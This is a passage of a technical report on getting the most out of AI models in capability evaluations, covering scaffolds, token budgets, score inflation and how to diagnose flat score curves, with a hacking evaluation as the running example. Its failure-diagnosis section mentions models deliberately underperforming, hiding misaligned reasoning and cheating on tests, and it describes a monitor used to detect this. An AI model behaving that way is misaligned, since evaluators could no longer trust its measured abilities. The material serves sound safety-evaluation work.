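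Other 2026 results support the same conclusion. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) asked models to improve an agent. Models working in their developer's own scaffold beat those in OpenCode, a general scaffold, in 10 of 20 pairings and lost the other 10. Against mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, the developers' own scaffolds won 6, lost 13 and tied once.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran each of three open-weight models on 642 software repairs with three scaffolds. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Scaffold choice explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, model choice explained 2.7%, and the task explained 32%.

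The first two models, however, solved at least about 96% of the tasks with every scaffold, so no scaffold could have helped them much. Inkling, which had more room to improve, solved 21 of the benchmark's 51 hardest tasks with its worst scaffold and 32 with its best, a difference of 22 percentage points. Scaffolds also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, according to Dan and colleagues.

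### Larger differences on general-assistant tasks

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA and found much larger effects. The first was a standard ReAct loop. The second had a planner, an actor that carried out the plan, and a rater that could send the work back. The third wrote one plan and then executed it. The table gives the scores on the harder of two question sets, excluding attempts that failed because of a fault involving Anthropic's service.

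| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The 28-point gap for Opus is the largest in the study, but it falls to 14 points if the interrupted attempts count as failures. The true gap is probably somewhere in between, because the fault tended to interrupt long runs that had fetched web pages, and those may well have been on the harder questions. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the loop.

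The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so they make a cleaner comparison. For Opus, their scores differed by about a point. The planner-then-executor design was 11 points better for Gemini but 26 points worse for Haiku. An evaluator who chose that design because it worked on Gemini would have badly underestimated Haiku.

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones. Reasoning was turned off for every model, so an explicit planning step may have replaced some of the reasoning the models would normally do themselves. The gaps might be smaller at the settings people normally use.

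*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar headline figure, but it deserves less weight. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on a simulated customer-service test, but the model attempted only 15 tasks with each scaffold, once each, so the difference amounts to four tasks.

### A floor, a steep region and a plateau

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, suggest a curve that would fit many of these results. An agent with no loop or tools is below the floor and can't do anything. Adding a few basics, such as a command line and a way to edit files, raises the score steeply. The score then plateaus, and further work mostly makes the agent safer or more convenient to use. On this view, InterCode's original agent was on the steep part of the curve, and METR's was already near the plateau.

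Barbaste and colleagues call this a guiding intuition and didn't test it. A test would hold the model and tasks fixed, choose a measure of complexity such as lines of code or number of tools, and find the simplest scaffold that reached a given success rate. Even then, complexity would differ from effort, because a team may need months to discover that a very simple design works.

Scores seem to plateau with less engineering work for stronger models, and published results on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, are at least consistent with this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23% and 39% depending on the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 34% and 54%. Pimpale and colleagues report a wider gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 33% under low elicitation to 62% under high elicitation. With Claude Opus 4.5, the 100-line mini-SWE-agent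 scored 76.8% and a far richer scaffold scored 77.6%. Different teams reported these numbers, however, and may have used different settings.

The closest thing to a real effort curve comes from an experiment in which AI models did the engineering. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on questions about what people in a story believe or want. The builders could check their work on 195 sample questions, and the researchers then measured the finished scaffolds on a test of 3,900. Claude Opus 4.7 built scaffolds at four levels of reasoning effort, six times at each level:

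| Builder's reasoning effort | Average test score |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | 48.8% |
| Low | 71.1% |
| Medium | 79.3% |
| High | 80.7% |
| Extra high | 85.6% |

The first scaffold brought by far the largest gain, as expected from the curve. The difference between medium and high is well within the variation between runs. But the scores hadn't plateaued, since a human-designed scaffold took the same model to 93.9%. The horizontal axis shows only a setting, and nobody can convert "extra high" into engineer-weeks.

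The number of revisions correlated only weakly with the final score across runs (0.17), although Qian and colleagues had encouraged the builders to test sparingly, and most tested only a handful of times. The quality of a builder's ideas mattered much more than the number of revisions.

More than half of these scaffolds contained ordinary code that solved some questions by fixed rules, without the model. If an evaluator writes a program that breaks into a server, the score measures the program and provides little evidence of the model's ability. The score may still be relevant if attackers could write the same program.

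### Whether more scaffold work would find much

This evidence may mean that scaffold work adds little once a developer has trained a model well to act as an agent. Developers now reward models in training for completing long tasks, which teaches them to plan, check results and recover from errors. Scaffolds used to supply these habits. If this reading is right, the hacking evaluator can fix obvious faults, confirm that the scaffold works, and spend the remaining time on other work.

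The opposing view is that evaluators have tried too few designs, mostly on tasks that developers already care about. Companies train models hardest on tasks where a computer can check the answer and customers will pay, especially coding. METR raised the concern about its own 2024 study that dangerous capabilities might be further from what OpenAI had optimised for, leaving more easy improvements to find. METR also could not fine-tune the model with full access to its weights.

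The coding results of 2026 mostly support the first view, and so does *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), which measured how much automatic scaffold improvement raised scores at different numbers of attempts. On all three benchmarks, the average gain was smaller at the largest number of attempts (64 or 128) than at one. Much of the gain came from the model succeeding more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. An evaluator who reports pass@30 may therefore gain less from a better scaffold than one who reports pass@1, though an attacker who gets only one try would still want the better scaffold.

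*ReCreate* (2026) makes the best case for trying more scaffold designs. It gave one model five human-designed scaffolds on the same set of software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all five. An evaluator using just the best scaffold would have recorded 37 solvable issues as failures. That scaffold would probably have solved some of the 37 if it had also had five attempts, so the number overstates what the different designs contributed.

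Qian and colleagues' results give mixed support to the idea that stronger models need less help from scaffolds. The same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 26 points and that of the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash by only 11. On the two benchmarks where Gemini already did best, the scaffolds lowered its score slightly. But on the one benchmark where Gemini started near 50%, it gained 42 points, slightly more than the weaker model did. A model that is strong in general can still have a lot of room to improve on a particular kind of task.

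On present evidence, the first view is right about swapping one competent scaffold for another in ordinary coding, which usually raises scores by a few points. The view is much less secure for unfamiliar tasks, which include many of the tests used to decide whether a model needs safeguards. Settling the question would require putting several engineer-weeks into a current frontier model on a dangerous and unusual task, and none of these experiments did that.

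The hacking evaluator should probably spend the first days reading failed runs, because fixing missing tools and broken output formats has produced the largest gains. Running the development tasks with a second scaffold of a quite different design also takes little effort, and shows whether the score depends heavily on the first scaffold.

### Picking the best scaffold inflates the score

Trying more designs creates the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose an evaluator tests ten scaffolds, each of which would truly score 40%, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. Some will look better than 40% by luck, and the evaluator will pick the luckiest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected score of the best of *n* scaffolds is

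E[best] = μ + c_n·σ,

where μ is the true score, σ is the standard error, and c_n is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten scaffolds c_n is about 1.54, so the winner is expected to show 40 + 1.54 × 3, or about 44.6%.

| Scaffolds tried | c_n | Expected score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 43.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 44.6% |
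| 20 | 1.87 | 45.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 46.7% |

With 100 tasks, the hacking evaluator's standard error is about 5 points. The best of twelve revisions that changed nothing would be expected to score about 50%, enough to reach the threshold by luck alone. This is the worst case, because it treats the twelve scores' errors as independent. All twelve revisions would run on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise every score together without making one revision look better than the others. If half of the variance is shared in this way, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from about 8 points to just under 6.

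Besides benefiting from luck, a scaffold can fit the quirks of the tasks used to choose it. In one experiment in *Bad Genius* (2026), an automatic method produced nine scaffolds and kept the one that did best on 30 questions. It scored 84.4% on those questions, compared with 81.1% for the original scaffold, a lead equivalent to one question. On new questions, it scored 9.8 points below the original.

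That is an extreme case of a common pattern. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) compared gains on the tasks used for the search with gains on held-out tasks. The held-out gain was smaller in 13 of 15 settings and less than half as large in 8. In 4 settings, the new scaffold did worse than the one it replaced. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the final test score fell below the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs, although this could be due to overfitting, a difference between the two sets of tasks, or both.

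The inflation is smaller when builders have more questions and make fewer comparisons, because luck then has less effect on the best score. In Qian and colleagues' study, builders had 195 sample questions and checked their scores about five times on average, and their best validation scores were only about 2 points above the test scores.

Choosing the winning scaffold on a second set of tasks helps only somewhat. When *Harness-Delta Attribution* tried this, the held-out score rose in 10 of 16 settings and fell in 6. This method may select a better scaffold, but the winner's score on the second set is inflated too. The evaluator therefore needs fresh tasks for the final measurement, and should run both the winner and the original scaffold on them. For a score near 40%, a standard error of 3 points requires about 270 tasks with one attempt each. With 30 tasks, the standard error is about 9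 points.

Legitimate successes on the old tasks still count towards the lower bound on what the model can do, but selecting prompts and scaffolds on those tasks inflates the success rate the evaluator should expect on new targets. Fresh tasks can be used as a test only once. If the evaluator changes the scaffold after a disappointing result and runs them again, they become development tasks.

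## Why headroom differs between knowledge questions and long agentic tasks

Larger token budgets added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and almost nothing on HealthBench, and changing the scaffold mattered far more on GAIA than in ordinary coding. An evaluator with a mixed set of tests needs a way to guess in advance where more effort will raise scores. There is good reason to expect little headroom on short knowledge questions and a lot on long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, but this simple rule has large exceptions.

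### Small errors compound over many steps

Suppose a task has *t* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is

P = p^t.

If better instructions raise the per-step success rate *p* from 98% to 99%, the score on one-step questions rises by one point, but the success rate on a 50-step task rises from 36% to 61%. The same improvement could therefore go unnoticed on a knowledge test but determine whether a model completes a long hacking task.

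Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 98% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. Raising accuracy to 99% extends that to about 69 steps.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes over a run. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as the words came up one by one. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 steps.

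Models became less accurate as the run went on, partly because earlier mistakes in their history led them to make more. An experiment that inserted wrong answers into the history confirmed this. Turning on reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, so a test with reasoning off may underestimate a model much more on long tasks than on short ones.

Error recovery works in the other direction. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the chance of a fatal mistake at each step falls to

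(1 − p)(1 − r).

An agent that gets 98% of steps right and repairs half its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. If the first agent repairs nine in ten mistakes, its success rate on the 50-step task is about 90%, compared with 36% if it repairs none. A debugging tool that lets the hacking model find its errors could therefore help more than a prompt that makes it slightly more careful.

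Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so researchers use the time a human would need instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained METR's results reasonably well. He has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task continues. If *h* is the length of task that the model completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

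P = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1. Hamilton's estimates cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for humans.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't involve a chain of steps. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, which gives a success rate of *h* / (*h* + *t*). The table shows what each account predicts if better elicitation doubles *h*.

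| Task length, relative to the original *h* | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 96% → 98% | 88% → 92% | 94% → 97% |
| Four times | 6% → 25% | 20% → 35% | 20% → 33% |
| One hundred times | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.1% | 1% → 2% |

The data don't show which account is right, but all three predict small gains on very short tasks, large gains on tasks a few times longer than the model can usually manage, and almost no gain on tasks far beyond its ability. The longest tasks in a suite therefore may not have the most headroom. MIRI found that larger models gained most on long, hard tasks while smaller models gained more on easier ones, which fits this pattern.

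### Longer tasks need more tokens

An agent also needs enough tokens to finish. AISI looked for the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, then compared its token count with the time a skilled human would need. The relationship was a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^a, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

Doubling the length of a task multiplies the minimum number of tokens used by 1.6 to 2. Because AISI took the run that used the fewest tokens across all models, the trend probably reflects the work a task requires and not just wasteful agents.

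A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. If a test gives every task 2.5 million tokens, a short task may get several times what it needs while a ten-hour task gets a fraction of what it needs.

AISI illustrates the trend by saying that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. An exponent between 0.7 and 1.0 would make an hour-long task take only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but these examples imply about a thousand times as many. The examples may describe typical runs instead of those that use the fewest tokens. Until AISI publishes the underlying work, an evaluator would do better to measure token use on a few tasks than to set a budget from the exponent or the examples.

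In AISI's tests, the time horizon of the best models grew about sevenfold when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. It would have grown at least 20-fold if tokens had been the only constraint. Many of the longer tasks were presumably still too hard for the models, however many tokens they had.

The trend seems to hold in mathematics too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens GPT-5.4 used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. Token use scaled with human time to the power of 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long took the model about 4.4 times as many tokens. Human time explained only about half of the variation, and the analysis left out problems that the model solved less than half the time.

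Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of a rising capability curve. The model may be finishing larger tasks, or it may be using more compute on tasks of the same size. An evaluator can tell which is happening by plotting short and long tasks separately. If only results on the long tasks improve, extra tokens for the short ones are wasted.

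*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains why the overall score on a suite of agentic tasks rises smoothly as the token budget grows. For a given model and task, the number of tokens needed for success varies little from run to run, at least on a logarithmic scale. Each task therefore goes from rarely solved to usually solved over a fairly narrow range of budgets. That range differs from task to task, which makes the overall curve smooth.

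### Whether the agent can check its work

More tokens help an agent only if it can use them to improve its work. An agent that runs its code and gets an error message can try to fix the fault, but one that has answered a question from memory may have no way to tell whether the answer is wrong.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this by comparing their runs with and without correctness feedback (on HealthBench, the feedback was a score). The table shows how many points later submissions added to the first submission's success rate. A HealthBench answer counts as a success here if it scores above the median.

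| Benchmark | Added without feedback | Added with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Repeated submission helped on every benchmark, but feedback made a statistically significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Humanity's Last Exam probably gained the most because the models had no tools there. On TerminalBench, they could already run commands and look at the results, which often showed whether a solution was correct even without feedback from the scaffold.

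Feedback seems to have worked by keeping the models searching. Without it, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions on average. Getting 90% of the gain took 13 submissions on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with three on FrontierMath and HealthBench.

As with pass@k, only users who can check the answers would get the extra points. Correctness feedback therefore belongs in the hacking test, but the 9.3-point gain is a better estimate for someone who asks an expert question without knowing the answer.

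*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) shows that more work does not always improve results when an agent has to rely on its own judgement. Agents had to keep working until they had used a set amount of context, on tasks that included coding, web search and reasoning. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and sometimes it fell from the start. One cause was that agents lost correct answers they had found earlier. Running several attempts instead made it more likely that at least one was right, but the agents often failed to pick it out.

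The experiment used mostly 2025 models and made agents continue when they would have stopped, so the decline may be smaller in current models. Even so, long agentic runs don't guarantee improvement. AISI similarly finds that they help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can spend them on one attempt or on ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalysing their runs. At the cap, both options use the same total tokens, and the ten attempts count as a success if any one succeeds.

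| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Fresh attempts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the other three, the model works in an environment that keeps its files and progress, and a new attempt has to repeat that work. Splitting the token budget across attempts helps only if each attempt has enough tokens to make useful progress. Jorgensen and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because if a model reliably needs about 10 million tokens to break into a server, ten attempts of 1 million will nearly always fail.

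The HealthBench gain is probably too high. Pass@10 counts the best of ten attempts, which favours answers that the AI judge happened to overrate. When McFadyen and colleagues compared this judge with two stronger ones, its scores were more than 0.2 too high on 17% of a sample of submissions and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. They argue that these errors cancel out on average, but counting only the best attempt is still likely to inflate the gain. The inflation is limited because the errors clustered on particular questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge almost never accepted a wrong answer, so that 19-point gain is more reliable.

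Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget into many short attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only 12 problems. Last year's policy of many short attempts may therefore be wrong for this year's model.

### Do knowledge questions have little headroom?

HealthBench fits the rule if the evaluator only increases the token budget, because every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. It fits less well if the evaluator also allows several answers and keeps the best.

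There is good evidence that long reasoning adds little on plain factual questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models without search or other tools. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they attempted questions they had declined with less reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that computation alone can't add information about the answer that a fixed model doesn't contain.

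That argument sets an upper limit, but a model may perform well below it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving the model the passage that led up to the fact and asking it to complete the statement or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably answer differently worded questions about 25–33% of them. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly.

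These findings are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared no reasoning with some reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared some with more. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, suggest roughly where the benefit ends. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised the model's accuracy on one set of factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%. Lengthening the filler improved accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and lowered it beyond that. Real reasoning did better than filler, largely because the model recalled related facts before answering.

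So a factual test can have considerable headroom if the evaluator left reasoning off, but very little once the model has reasoned for a few thousand tokens. Zhao and colleagues' limit also applies only to a model working alone. A search tool can supply information the model lacks, so an evaluator who cares about users with internet access should probably test with one.

Humanity's Last Exam is a clearer exception to the rule. It is a question-and-answer benchmark, but scores kept rising well past its usual budget of 64,000 tokens. Many expert questions require reasoning as well as recall, and a model can try other approaches if its first one is wrong.

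SWE-Bench Pro is an exception in the other direction. Its tasks are agentic, but raising the token budget above the usual level barely improved results, because the usual budget was already enough for nearly all the repairs the models could make with that scaffold.

Even two agentic tests from the same field can respond differently to increased spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed finished runs of security agents under smaller budgets. Success on the Cybench hacking challenges rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive test in which agents investigate security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better. The BOTS result partly reflects differences between models, so it is weaker evidence of how a larger budget would affect any one model.

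### What predicts headroom better than the label

The most useful comparison is between the usual token budget and the number of tokens that successful runs need. It explains why SWE-Bench Pro gained so little, and an evaluator can make it from existing logs. If runs are still succeeding near the token cap, a larger budget would probably produce more successes.

Headroom also depends on task difficulty. Tasks that the model solves occasionally, or that are a few times longer than those it usually completes, have more headroom than tasks it always solves or cannot begin. Another factor is whether the model can check its own answers, which it can do for code, exploits and some mathematics but usually not for factual questions. The evaluator should also check whether failures come from missing information, since a document or search tool may fix these when millions of extra tokens would not.

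McFadyen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that headroom depends on whether a task gives the model chances to search, revise and verify. This fits their results on seven benchmarks well, but they proposed it after seeing those results. Nobody has yet used these features to predict headroom on new tests and then checked the predictions.

### Dividing effort across a mixed test suite

Suppose the developer asks the hacking evaluator to add 200 factual questions to the 100 hacking tasks. Of the hacking tasks, 70 take an expert less than an hour and 30 take longer. The evaluator can afford about 4.8 billion tokens, or $4,800 at the earlier price of $1 per million. One reasonable division is:

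| Group | Tasks | Attempts per task | Cap per attempt | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 200 | 10 | 16,000 tokens | 32 million |
| Hacking, under an hour | 70 | 5 | 5 million | 1.75 billion |
| Hacking, an hour or more | 30 | 2 | 50 million | 3 billion |

The factual questions make up two thirds of the suite but use less than 1% of the tokens. If the evaluator instead split the tokens equally across five attempts at each of the 300 tasks, each attempt would get about 3.2 million. That is far more than a factual question can use but too little for the hacking tasks that AISI's models solved only with more than 10 million.

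Two attempts are enough to show that a model can sometimes solve a long task, but not how reliably it does so. If the short tasks need less than their cap, the evaluator can use the remainder for more attempts at the long tasks. The groups should have separate scores, because a combined average would depend on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains. METR considers a single score at a reasonable budget sufficient when a group's curve is nearly flat. The evaluator needs the whole curve only for groups whose scores are still improving.

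Most of the two weeks of staff time should go to the hacking tasks, especially to giving the model tools to test its exploits and examining its failures on tasks just beyond what it can already do. For the factual questions, an engineer can check that reasoning is on, try one longer reasoning setting, and decide whether the people of concern would have a search tool.

A small pilot can help set the caps. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, so its maximum total token use was over a thousand times the pilot's. If the pilot shows that a model is clearly stronger than its predecessor, the old caps are probably too low. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so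 the evaluator should save some of the longest runs for tasks that no earlier model has completed.

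## Telling a real plateau from one the test set-up created

If the hacking evaluator doubles the token budget and the score stays at 42%, the model may have reached the limit of its ability or a limit the evaluator set. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps and timeouts can make a curve look flat when extra compute would still help. An evaluator can easily mistake this for a real plateau, because the curve would also be flat after enough elicitation effort.

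To tell a real plateau from one the test set-up created, the evaluator finds out what ended each failed run, removes the causes unrelated to the model's ability, and reruns those tasks. If the score still doesn't change, a few further checks can strengthen the evidence for a real plateau, but they can't prove it.

### What ended the failed runs

The software that runs the test records some causes of failure. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, identifies timeouts, turn limits and context overflow mainly from these records, and has a language model look for reasoning errors in the transcripts. It makes sense to count the recorded causes first, since identifying them takes little judgement. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled each sampled run. Failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the agent's report, were easier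 to settle than failures of the agent's judgement.

Counting why runs ended can explain part of a flat curve. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs ended because they ran out of tokens, compared with only 7.9% of SWE-Bench Pro runs. The scaffold's rule against repeated answers ended the other SWE-Bench Pro runs. A larger token budget could not have extended those runs, so the rule may account for some of the flatness.

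But a limit that a model reaches may not have lowered its score, and the only way to find out is to raise the limit. In the Cybench result described earlier, a model often ran out of tokens, yet a much larger budget barely helped it.

People outside the evaluation team can seldom make even the simple count, because reports often omit the limits that were set. Of the 61 earlier reports that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 57 didn't state a turn cap, 47 didn't state a time limit, and 28 didn't state how many submissions were allowed.

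| False cause | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap or timeout | Runs end at the same turn or minute with tokens left | Raise that limit |
| Lost context | The agent repeats work or forgets a finding, often after the scaffold shortens its history | Keep more history, or have the agent take notes |
| Too few submissions | Runs end after one wrong answer with most of the budget unspent | Allow more submissions |
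| Giving up early, or not knowing the budget | Runs have about the same length at every budget | Show the remaining budget and ask the agent to continue |
| Broken tools | The same error appears across unrelated tasks | Run the commands by hand |
| Broken scoring | The scorer rejects answers that look right | Regrade a sample by hand |
| Refusals | The agent declines, or only describes what it would do | Use a version that doesn't refuse |
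| Deliberate underperformance | Scores are out of line with similar tests, or the reasoning mentions holding back | Read the reasoning; compare with other evidence |
| Faulty remaining tasks | Every model fails the same tasks, however often it tries | Check that a known solution passes |

Lost context can be hard to spot because the agent may carry on confidently without it. The scaffold in METR's 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o cut the middle out of long transcripts and kept the instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones. This could have removed a password that the agent had found halfway through.

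The fault can also be in the copy of the model the developer supplies. During its two-week evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its runs.

Refusals need their own category, because a refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether the hacking model could have written one. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, distinguishes planning errors from cases in which a safety policy or a website's restrictions block an agent that has a valid plan.

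The signs of deliberate underperformance are the least reliable. METR looked for it in 81 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An AI monitor flagged seven, and manual review found that all seven were false alarms. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples, so it can miss cases even when the reasoning reveals them. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and called its own evidence weak.

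### Agents that stop too soon

An agent may use about the same effort whatever its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro budgets of 30 and 100 tool calls in a plain ReAct scaffold. The model averaged 13.77 searches with the smaller budget and 14.24 with the larger one. Its accuracy barely changed because it stopped at the first plausible answer. The paper also found that making agents aware of their budget improved their performance.

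A stronger model won't necessarily manage its budget better. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier agents predict at each step how much more budget they would need. The correlation between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35. Five agents are too few for a precise estimate, but it would be unwise to assume that a new model will manage its budget well.

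A jump at the very end of a curve is another warning sign. METR's curves count a run as a failure until the agent submits its work, and an agent may rush to submit as its token budget runs out. Some models in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report showed a late rise because the scaffold reminded them to submit when they were nearly out of tokens. During the flat stretch before such a jump, agents may already have finished work that they hadn't yet submitted.

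### When the remaining tasks are faulty

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details missing from the instructions.

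About 82 tasks were faulty, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. Leading scores were already close to that, so much of the apparent plateau may have come from the benchmark. But 84% wasn't a firm limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the material in training.

The same problem complicates the flat SWE-Bench Pro curve. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. The models in the McFadyen study averaged 67% at the token cap, suspiciously close to the 70% that would remain. However, the study used only 100 of the 731 public tasks, and nobody has reported how many of those 100 are faulty. Other frontier models have reached 80.3% on the full public set. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that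 accept incomplete repairs, which raises scores. Faulty tasks probably contributed to the plateau, but by an unknown amount.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the rule of thumb that if a frontier model fails a task on all of 100 attempts, the task is most often broken. For example, one audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that didn't say where to save a script, although the tests checked only one location. The rule is less reliable for tests designed to be beyond current models, such as AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete but its successors could. Anthropic also suggests keeping a reference solution that passes the scorer, which shows directly that a task is solvable.

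Evaluators who look for faults only in failed runs will bias the score upwards. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results, the time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this approach highly biased because it had investigated only failures. METR had also marked 14 runs as failures after a separate check for possible cheating, which lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Correcting errors among the successes therefore changed the horizon about as much as correcting errors among the failures.

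### METR's three kinds of failure

An evaluator can't fix every failure, and shouldn't fix some of them on the test tasks. METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily elicitation could remove them. *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. *Real* failures have no obvious fix. *Trade-offs* have an easy fix for the task at hand that might worsen performance on other tasks.

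| Category | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent waits for a human's approval that will never come | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, correct the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important types, or decide to treat them as spurious | Leave what remains, or treat it as spurious if that was the decision |

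The direction of an agent's errors helps to separate spurious failures from real ones. If the agent always assumes that a task should be easier than it is, one added instruction may correct it. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will use, METR treats the failure as real. An attentive person should also be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of this kind without expert knowledge of the task.

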